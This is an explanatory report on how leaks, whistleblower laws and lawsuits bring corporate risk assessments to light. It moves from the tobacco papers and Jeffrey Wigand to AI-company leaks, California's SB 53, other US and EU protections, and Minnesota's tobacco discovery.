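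In 1995 Wigand gave an interview to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He alleged that Brown and Williamson executives saw cigarettes as "a delivery device for nicotine" and that the company used additives such as ammonia to strengthen nicotine's effect. CBS's lawyers feared that the company would sue the network for inducing him to break his contract. In such a lawsuit, it would hardly matter whether he was telling the truth. CBS held the interview back in November 1995 and broadcast it in full only on 4 February 1996. By then Wigand had testified under subpoena in Mississippi's lawsuit and the *Wall Street Journal* had published his testimony, so broadcasting the interview was much less risky for CBS.

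Brown and Williamson sued Wigand and hired investigators, who compiled a dossier of about 500 pages on his private life for the press. Reporters checked it and found many of its accusations trivial or unsupported. Wigand also said he received anonymous death threats.

Few of Williams's documents dated from after the mid-1980s. Wigand joined the company later, so he could describe a period they barely covered. Lawyers could also question him, and he could explain what a chemical process was for, which a memo often leaves unclear. But his evidence depended on his credibility, which gave the company a reason to attack him, whereas attacks on Williams, even fair ones, did not change what the general counsel had written in 1963.

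### How to judge a leaked document

An investigator should start with provenance, the chain of people who held the document between its author and the reader. Historians can now trace the Brown and Williamson papers from the law firm to the library, but when Glantz received them in May 1994, the only name he had for the sender was a cartoon character's. When part of the chain is unknown, the investigator has to rely more on the contents, checking whether the author held that job on that date, whether the meeting took place, and whether the document mentions something a forger could not have known. Volume also used to suggest that documents were authentic, since few people could forge 4,000 consistent pages. A language model can now produce them quickly, so correct formatting and a convincing corporate tone are weak evidence.

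Williams's set was incomplete because the documents had been selected twice. The law firm was looking for damaging documents, and he copied the ones that seemed most important to him. A set like this can prove that a particular executive knew something, but not how many colleagues agreed, because nobody had a reason to copy the dull or reassuring memos. With any leak, an investigator should list the missing items that ought to exist, such as replies, attachments, later drafts and minutes. If a missing item could reverse the meaning of a document, the investigator should try to get it before publishing, or tell readers that it is missing.

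Corroboration counts only if it is independent. Green's private papers added support because they came from a different person with different interests. Five news articles that all quote one leaked memo are still one source. A company that disputes a document's meaning but not its text has also come close to confirming that the document is genuine, though "no comment" is not evidence either way.

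Williams wanted the public to know, but he also wanted money, at one point $2.5 million from the law firm. Scruggs later helped him buy a house and a sailboat and paid him $3,000 a month for a job that required no work. This is a good reason to distrust Williams's own statements and to wonder what he left out. It has little bearing on whether the memos are authentic, because other people wrote them years before he saw them. Motive matters far more when the leak is an unnamed person's account, because readers then have no document to examine independently.

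### What leaks from AI companies have revealed

Most leaks from frontier developers are of that weaker type. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, has published a catalogue of 22 cases. Six involve named people, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who called in 2024 for a right to warn the public about AI risks, and Shane Jones of Microsoft, who raised concerns the same year about violent output from an image generator. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers the other 16, which date from March 2025 to February 2026.

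Going by AIWI's descriptions, four of the 16 anonymous cases rest at least partly on internal documents:

- In mid-2025 xAI employees disclosed an analysis of internal code and a legal letter to lawmakers, after someone had altered the hidden instructions of the company's chatbot, Grok, and it had produced antisemitic output.
- In August 2025 a Meta employee leaked a 200-page policy that allowed the company's chatbots to talk to children in romantic or sensual terms.
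- In December 2025 reporters obtained a message from OpenAI's chief strategy officer for a story that the company had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms.
- In February 2026 former staff of xAI and its sister company X shared documents for a story that safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that their AI tools could enable child sexual abuse material.

Ten more rely on unnamed sources, from just one in one case to more than 30 in another. The last two use both named and unnamed sources.

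The Meta policy is the best authenticated of the four because the company confirmed that the document existed and then revised it. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had also approved it, so it couldn't be dismissed as one employee's opinion. But because it was a set of rules rather than an assessment of harm, an investigator would have to compare it with what Meta was telling parents and regulators about children's safety in the same months to establish a gap. The xAI story of February 2026 comes closer to a record of known risk, provided the documents include the warnings and show who received them.

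Accounts from unnamed people can still be good evidence. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said in April 2025 that the company had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and that testers sometimes examined an earlier version of a model than the one released. AIWI notes that METR, an outside evaluator, corroborated the account. Several sources with direct knowledge, backed by a named outside organization, make a reasonable case that testing time shrank. Readers would need internal schedules and test reports to know what the company itself thought it was missing as a result.

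AIWI acknowledges in *Case Studies* that it did not contact any of the companies to check the accounts. The summary attributes six of the 16 anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but the list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI. AIWI also lists a French police raid on xAI's offices as a consequence of leaks, though its entry says only that the raid came days after a newspaper story. The counts cover only the cases AIWI chose to publish, so they can't show which company is the most secretive or the most dangerous.

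### How companies look for the source

One of the 16 cases is about a company's search for leakers. In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security team had built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. According to the report, staff gave it a news article, and it compared the text with internal communications to find who could have seen the leaked information. AIWI lists three outlets for this story but only one key source, a person familiar with the matter, so the account is plausible but weakly supported.

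Each new leak can help a company narrow its search for the source by comparing the lists of people who had access to each file. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and three leaked files were each open to 200 of them. If the three lists were unrelated, the expected number of people on all three by chance would be 4,000 × (200/4,000)³, or 0.5, and the leaker would stand out. In practice, colleagues often read the same files. If one team of 200 had access to all three, the search would still leave 200 suspects, and managers who treated access as proof would accuse innocent people. Journalists face a related difficulty because publishing a document's exact wording lets readers verify it but also makes it easier to trace.

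People who record conversations can face criminal charges, as the prosecution of former OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan shows. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

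Alfozan's purpose is in dispute. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings of meetings, some with AI-generated transcripts, and regular contact with Saudi officials. His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that a magistrate judge granted him $1 million bail on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. Prosecutors asked the court to revoke bail, and a hearing was set for 3 December.

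Press coverage also needs checking. According to a photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), Alfozan planted the device on 5 October, but OpenAI had found it five days earlier. The footage probably shows a man checking behind the television after the company had installed a camera, as ABC News describes.

Nothing made public so far suggests that Alfozan was trying to expose a safety problem, so his case is a poor example of a leak. It still matters to would-be leakers because the offence doesn't depend on a wish to sell secrets, so an employee who secretly records conversations out of an honest safety concern could also commit a crime. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, but secretly recording other people's can bring up to five years in prison. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation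 to consent to being recorded.

### The companies' case against leaks

AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than cigarette makers had. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Google engineer accused of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. A security team that notices an employee copying files can't easily tell whether the files are meant for a journalist or a rival. Safety records can also be dangerous if they describe how to get past a model's safeguards. If someone had leaked that Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off for some users before the fault was fixed, the leak could have helped people who wanted to misuse the model find the gap.

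Leaks can also damage trust among staff. People who expect their words to end up in a newspaper may write less down and send it to fewer colleagues, but a safety team needs frank memos about a model's failings. The tobacco papers offer some support for this concern. Glantz describes how the industry tightened its control over what its scientists could study and write, to avoid creating records that might hurt it in court.

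The security argument is strong for model weights, working attack methods and unrepaired faults, but weak for most of the material that has become public. A policy on how chatbots may talk to children, for example, does not help an attacker. When a document contains both kinds of material, a journalist can withhold the technical details and still report that managers knew of the danger, or wait until the company has fixed the fault. The argument about trust also leaves out the effect on employees of hearing their employer say things in public that they know to be untrue. Most leakers may not be hostile to internal channels, since in four of AIWI's six named cases the insider raised the concern inside the company first.

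## Reporting through legally protected channels

Brown and Williamson sued Jeffrey Wigand for speaking about the company after he had signed lifelong secrecy terms. Whistleblower laws prohibit employers from punishing people in his position, but only when a report meets certain conditions. An employee who raises the wrong kind of concern, holds the wrong job or tells the wrong person may get no protection, even if the report is true. Someone at a frontier developer should therefore check, before speaking, whether the concern involves a breach of law, whether the law protects people in that job, who may receive the report, and what a court could do if the company retaliates.

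### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have barred former staff from criticising the company indefinitely, even if they relied only on public facts. The San Francisco Public Press reported that William Saunders, who had resigned from an OpenAI safety team in February 2024, later told a Senate hearing that people who signed also had to keep the agreement secret. The silence of former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints.

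OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. It then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the clause was mutual. A second dispute followed in July, when insiders said the company's secrecy agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such reports. It published its whistleblowing policy a few months later, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts.

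In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise those concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. This was largely correct for private-sector employees in California, where most of the signatories worked.

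### A breach of law, or a danger that breaks none

According to Transformer, around two-thirds of the top 50 AI companies are in California, so that state's law will govern many cases. Its general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of federal, state or local law, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, urged the state's AI advisers to recommend protecting those employees too.

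California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers new legal duties, and an employee can report a breach of any of them. The duties include a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a gap between a company's internal assessment of such a risk and its public claims can itself break the law. The developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so a report is stronger if it includes evidence of what the speakers knew. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the first time employees have had protection for correcting their companies' statements about frontier safety, though only to the authorities and not in public.

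The act also protects some reports of lawful danger. A report of this kind has to satisfy all of the following conditions:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.
- The danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
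- In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger.

These conditions exclude many dangers. A fault that could kill or injure 40 people is below the minimum. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to hundreds of users at different times would fail the single-incident test, however many died. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count at any scale, and neither does a danger from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

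But the act does not require the employee to prove that a catastrophe will happen; a reasonable belief in a foreseeable risk is enough. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball", and the newspaper itself listed reports made before any harm as unprotected. The act's text doesn't support that reading. The confusion probably comes from the term "critical safety incident", which mostly refers to harm that has already occurred. The act uses that term to define which employees it covers, but uses "catastrophic risk" to define the dangers they may report.

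New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws built on the same template as California's SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three and calls mandated transparency the right starting point. For an employee with a safety concern, however, the older general laws of New York and Illinois matter more than their new AI laws. A March 2026 amendment brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, but the act has no whistleblower provisions, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. New York workers rely instead on section 740 of the state's labour law, which covers any activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of casualties.

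Illinois has one whistleblower law for frontier developers and another that covers all employees. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats SB 53's conditions for frontier developers. The state's Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who tells a government agency in good faith about a substantial and specific danger, so a worker in Chicago who reports a risk of 40 deaths has a better claim than one in San Francisco.

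Sen. Chuck Grassley introduced a national version, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues, and Reps. Lieu and Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, as well as reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model. But *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found in June that Congress had stalled on federal AI regulation, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. A rival proposal, the Great American AI Act, could weaken existing protection. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) warns that it would override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal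 law overrides it.

### Who the laws protect

SB 53 protects reports of dangers that break no law only when they come from a "covered employee", which the act defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Other employees are still protected under California's general whistleblower statute if they report a breach of SB 53. Whether the company broke the law therefore matters most for people outside safety teams, who have no protection for reporting conduct that was reckless but legal.

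The San Francisco Public Press found that earlier drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced dozens of lines with the present, much narrower definition. A California Legislature analysis of the 2 September version still described protection for people other than employees. The governor's expert panel had recommended covering contractors and third parties, and SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered them.

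Nobody has said publicly who asked for the change. The bill's author, Sen. Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. These accounts show that companies wanted narrower protection, but not which of them, if any, wrote the definition.

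The definition's scope is also unsettled. The Institute for Law & AI points out that critical safety incidents include thefts of model weights that cause a loss, so a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks the wording probably covers most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

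California's protections exclude contractors, a serious omission because developers often hire outsiders to attack and test their models. A contractor who works full time for one company for a long period might persuade a court that he is really an employee. New York's general law covers individual contractors and former employees. SB 53 doesn't mention former employees, so it is unclear whether it protects someone who first reports a danger after leaving. California's general statute, though, forbids a new employer from punishing people for reports they made in an earlier job.

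The European Union protects the widest group. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers current and former employees, job applicants, self-employed people and those who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also covers colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation. The institute regrets that SB 53 excludes relatives, because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

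### Who may receive the report

A covered employee in California may report a problem to a manager, to another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it, to the state attorney general or to a "federal authority". The employee doesn't have to try the company first. New York's law generally requires workers to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

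Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting among the Illinois act's distinctive features, but those provisions copy California's almost word for word.

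Under SB 53, an employee may use the internal channel on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation applies only if the employee had reasonable cause. Someone who sincerely misreads a test result could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the act if the company identified and fired them. Identifying them may be easy if few people saw the result, and the act doesn't forbid a company from trying.

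SB 53 exempts reports to the attorney general from the state's public records law, though the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the reports, which will give the first official evidence of how employees are using the law. An authority with the power to act can thus learn from a protected report about a gap between a company's internal risk assessments and its public safety claims years before the public does. The attorney general may also do little with the report, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

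It is unclear whether California law protects employees who report to legislators. The institute doubts that "federal authority" includes individual members of Congress, although the general statute protects employees who give information to a public body holding an inquiry. New York's law expressly includes legislators in the public bodies that can receive a report.

Reporting to the SEC is useful when a safety problem also affects investors. Federal law protects people who report possible securities violations, so an employee would have to argue, for example, that the company misled investors about a model's test results. The SEC can hear such a complaint about a private company, because the anti-fraud rules apply to private share sales too. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects only people who have already reported to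 the SEC, not those who have told only their managers. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports and reports to members of Congress, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities.

The SEC also pays whistleblowers whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, awarding them 10% to 30% of the money collected. Bullock and Arnold put the total at more than $2.2 billion for over 444 people, or about $5 million each on average, though a few very large awards raise the average. None of the state AI laws offers anything similar. An SEC rule also forbids anyone from impeding a person's contact with the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement, so the July 2024 complaints about OpenAI's agreements were potentially serious.

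The EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The EU AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025, but the directive's protection for reports about the AI Act began only on 2 August 2026. The directive lets people report directly to an authority, and it treats reports to EU offices the same way as reports to national ones. It protects people who report acts that break EU rules or defeat their purpose, but not people who report dangers outside those rules.

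No US law described here expressly protects an employee of a private developer who goes to the press. The EU directive offers such protection in limited cases, chiefly when the authorities have failed to act in time or the person has reasonable grounds to think the danger is imminent. US federal employees also have more freedom to speak to the press. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off certain flights.

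The table sets out the main differences.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover lawful dangers? | Who may receive a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Yes, above 50 casualties or $1 billion | Attorney general, federal authority, managers, covered colleagues with power to act |
| California general law | All employees | No | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with power to act, official inquiries |
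| New York general law | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Yes | Supervisors and public bodies, including legislators |
| Illinois general law | All employees | Yes | Government agencies, supervisors, board members, official inquiries |
| US securities laws | People who report to the SEC, and staff of listed companies who report internally | No | SEC, and in some cases managers and Congress |
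| EU directive | Workers of nearly every kind, including contractors, and their relatives | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | Employer, national authorities, EU offices, and the public in limited cases |
| Federal AI bill (not law) | Current and former employees | Yes | Government officials and the employer |

### What follows retaliation

SB 53 makes it fairly easy for a covered employee to start a case. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues, and it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal.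 An employee who wins can also recover lawyers' fees.

California can fine a company only up to $10,000 for breaking the state's whistleblower law, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a "large" developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger deterrent, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for not providing compensatory or punitive damages or setting a proper time limit for suing. The act does let employees combine its remedies with those in other state laws, so a fired evaluator would probably bring several claims at once.

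Illinois's AI act forbids retaliation but does not list it among the breaches that carry a penalty, and it creates no private right to sue. An employee would have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which has its own remedies.

Dodd-Frank offers double back pay to people whose company punishes them for reporting to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley offers reinstatement and ordinary back pay, but gives employees only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. Even a strong claim can take years to resolve. AIWI lists the case of Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla in Norway in 2021. He has won two legal cases, but the dispute was still going on in March 2026.

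### Three invented cases

Suppose a safety evaluator at a large developer in San Francisco finds that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company leaves the result out of its system card and describes the risk as low, so she writes to the attorney general. SB 53 covers her job and names the attorney general as a recipient, and she can base her report on both the danger and the misleading statement. If the company fires her two weeks later and cites poor performance, good reviews up to the date of her letter would make its defence difficult.

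Her position could still weaken if colleagues repeated the test and found nothing, because the company could then argue that she no longer had reasonable cause. The files she attaches could also weaken it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who give trade secrets to a government official in confidence, but only for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation of law. She should therefore say in the letter which legal duty she thinks the company has broken, as well as describing the danger.

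A sales engineer in the same office learns of the result and tells a reporter. He is probably not a covered employee under SB 53, and neither that law nor the general California statute lists the press as a recipient, so the company can probably fire him. The reporter, like the radio host in *Bartnicki*, faces much less legal risk. The general statute would have protected the engineer if he had sent the same facts to the attorney general as evidence of a misleading statement.

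The engineer's position would be less clear in Illinois after 1 January 2027. The new law adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against an employee for disclosing, in good faith, any violation of the AI act. Unlike most of the provisions around it, the sentence does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so he could argue that it covers a disclosure to a newspaper. The company would answer that the AI act has its own list of recipients, which does not include the press. He would be unwise to rely on the sentence until a court has interpreted it.

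Suppose a freelance tester in Dublin works for a firm that an American developer has hired. She sees results that contradict the documents the developer prepared for the EU AI Office, and reports this through the office's tool. The directive protects self-employed people and contractors' staff, and it forbids reprisals such as cancelling a contract or blacklisting someone. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that it concerned a breach. Her case would be weaker if the developer had merely departed from the voluntary code of practice, since that isn't automatically a breach of the AI Act.

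The answer is much less certain if she does the same work from California or Nairobi. The directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, and an American court would not necessarily apply Irish employment law to a contract that a US firm cancelled in California. She could still send the report, and the AI Office could still use it, but she might have no remedy if she lost her work.

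### What the companies offer their own staff

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. The outlet Transformer judged it general and short on specific guarantees, and objected that the reporting channels run through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In late 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish a policy. Alphabet and Meta did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would do the same.

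Since January 2026, SB 53 has required a large developer's policy to include the anonymous channel, the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors. The company must also tell covered employees about their rights. The act doesn't require the company to publish its policy or to put someone independent in charge of the channel. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees may avoid a channel run by in-house lawyers or by an executive they might want to report.

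Outsiders would learn more from figures on how a company's reporting channel is used than from any policy. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. OpenAI had not agreed to do this at the time of Transformer's report. A count of zero, though, could mean either that staff had no concerns or that they didn't trust the channel. Koch also said that an AI company he would not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for more openness about reporting channels.

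Anyone assessing a company's attitude to dissent should ask for the severance and arbitration terms its employees sign, as well as its whistleblowing policy. Meta, for example, used an arbitration clause in the contract of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, to stop her from promoting her critical book about the company.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes his account. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. He says that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards Kim proposed for Grok. According to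 Kim, Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. He is seeking unspecified damages.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The published account is therefore Kim's alone, and his allegations are not findings. An investigator would want the draft of the presentation, Kim's messages to Ba and any record of why Ba dismissed him. Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks, and he sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. The company could use both facts to question his motives.

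Ba dismissed Kim before SB 53 took effect, so Kim can't easily rely on its protection for reporting dangers that break no law. The older statute protects him only if he reported a suspected violation of the law, so his lawyers argue in the complaint that neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". A central issue may become whether a warning about future violations counts as a report of a violation. Kim complained to people who already knew the facts, but that shouldn't matter, because the California Supreme Court ruled in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that such a report can still qualify.

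### Is "danger" too vague a standard?

Kim's difficulty illustrates the practical argument for protecting reports of dangers that break no law. When the law protects only reports of illegality, an engineer with a safety concern has to find a statute that the company might be breaking, and a court then examines that statute instead of the concern. Bullock and Arnold argue that legislation often lags far behind new technology. They cite Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. Its legal status remained uncertain until courts ruled on it, and its successors raised the question again.

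Employers object that they can't know in advance which complaints the law will protect. Staff at an AI company argue about risk constantly, and a manager might hesitate to discipline a poor performer who had once called a model dangerous. Gandhi, who supported SB 53, feared that many people would unfairly use too broad a law against companies. There is also a real risk that a departing employee will pass on valuable secrets and call it whistleblowing.

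Federal civil service law protects employees who reveal a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". This standard is less vague than it sounds, because courts and agencies have applied it for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that such a danger should be judged by how likely the harm is, how soon it could occur and how serious it would be. A claim that next month's release can help a novice make a pathogen, with test results attached, could pass that test, but a claim that AI might one day be bad for humanity would fail. Railway workers have similar protection for reporting hazardous conditions, so private employers have operated under this kind of rule too.

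The concern about trade secrets is better founded, but legislators can address it by limiting who may receive a report. The federal AI bill protects disclosures within the company and to the government, but not to the media. An official who receives a secret in confidence is much less likely than a newspaper to pass it to a competitor.

California instead limited which dangers count, with its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. These give companies some certainty, but they make employees estimate the size of an accident that has never happened. In a hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold, a company finds that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company then releases the model with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results. Tens of millions is far below $1 billion, so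 SB 53 would not protect an evaluator for reporting the danger unless the damage to infrastructure took the total over one of the thresholds. The act might not protect her for reporting the false statement either, because it bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework.

Bullock and Arnold warned California against protecting only reports that a company had broken its own policies, because that would give companies a reason to adopt weak ones. SB 53 protects other reports too, but under it a large developer also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, and any employee can report that breach. A company that promises little in its framework therefore gives its staff less to report. A standard based on the danger itself would apply equally to all companies, however careful they are.

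## Lawsuits: obtaining internal documents and getting them unsealed

A lawsuit can bring out a company's internal risk assessments even when no insider will leak or report them, because a court can order the company to hand over its files. This works only if the case lasts long enough, the documents still exist and the judge lets outsiders read them.

Court papers contain allegations, exhibits and findings, which carry very different weight. An allegation is one side's untested account, usually made in the complaint that opens the case. An exhibit is a document or other item that a party submits to the court. A document can prove that someone wrote something, but not that the writer was right. A finding is what a judge or jury concludes after hearing both sides. News stories often present allegations as exhibits and exhibits as findings.

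### Getting past dismissal

A defendant usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the case. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a complaint in a US federal court must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. Plaintiffs who suspect concealment therefore need facts about what the company knew before they can demand its files. Securities fraud cases are harder still because, since 1995, federal law has generally halted discovery until the judge rules on dismissal. Plaintiffs often get their first facts from a leak or a whistleblower.

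Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the cigarette industry in August 1994, three months after the Brown and Williamson papers reached Congress. Individual smokers had been suing since the 1950s and losing. The companies argued first that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer, and later that everyone knew the risks and smoked by choice. Minnesota largely avoided these arguments by suing for the cost of treating smokers, partly under consumer protection laws, which did not require it to show that anyone had relied on a particular false statement.

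### Thirty-five million pages

Minnesota refused the tobacco industry's offer to hand over only the documents it had disclosed in earlier cases, although many lawyers thought in 1994 that the important ones were already public. *Decades of Deceit* (1999), by Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, who represented the state and the insurer, describes the results. Their account is partisan, but it cites court orders and numbered documents that readers can check.

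| Company | Pages produced before the suit | Pages produced in Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Williamson | 1,350 | More than 4 million |
| Philip Morris | About 140,000 | More than 6 million |
| British American Tobacco (BAT) group in England | None | Several million |
| All defendants | Several million | About 35 million |

The companies resisted at every step, and their lawyers claimed not to know what the state meant by "addictive" or "smoking and health". Such tactics had worked in earlier cases. In 1988 a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote that the company won cases by making its opponents spend all their money. In 1993 the law firm behind the best-known smokers' suits asked to withdraw after ten years of litigation.

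The number of pages was also an obstacle. The trial judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, calculated that five lawyers, each reading a page a minute for twelve hours a day, five days a week, would need nine years to read nine million pages. At that rate, the eventual 35 million would have taken about 37 years. The companies already had indexes of their own files, and Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its own. The state fought for sixteen months to get the indexes. Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to hand over the factual entries, such as dates, authors and titles, and to remove anything that revealed a lawyer's thinking. Investigators in any large case should ask early for an existing index, because they can use it both to search the files and to identify documents the company has not handed over.

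Some of the most sensitive research was abroad. Philip Morris owned a laboratory in Cologne, and the company's former research director, Thomas Osdene, had written a note about shipping documents there and destroying letters sent to his home. When the state's lawyers asked him about the note, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Philip Morris argued that it didn't have to search its foreign affiliates' files. Fitzpatrick called this "an egregious attempt to hide information" and ordered the company to produce the files.

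American Tobacco never fully complied with Fitzpatrick's orders. He told the jury it could assume that the missing research would have hurt the company, and he imposed penalties totalling $500,000 on American and its successor, Brown and Williamson. The jury instruction was probably the greater threat, since the state was seeking billions.

### Privilege and the crime-fraud exception

The companies withheld more than 230,000 documents as privileged. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The related work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit, although a court can order a party to release the factual part if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't reasonably get it elsewhere. Neither rule lets a company withhold a fact just because someone told it to a lawyer, or a laboratory report just because a scientist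 sent a copy to the legal department.

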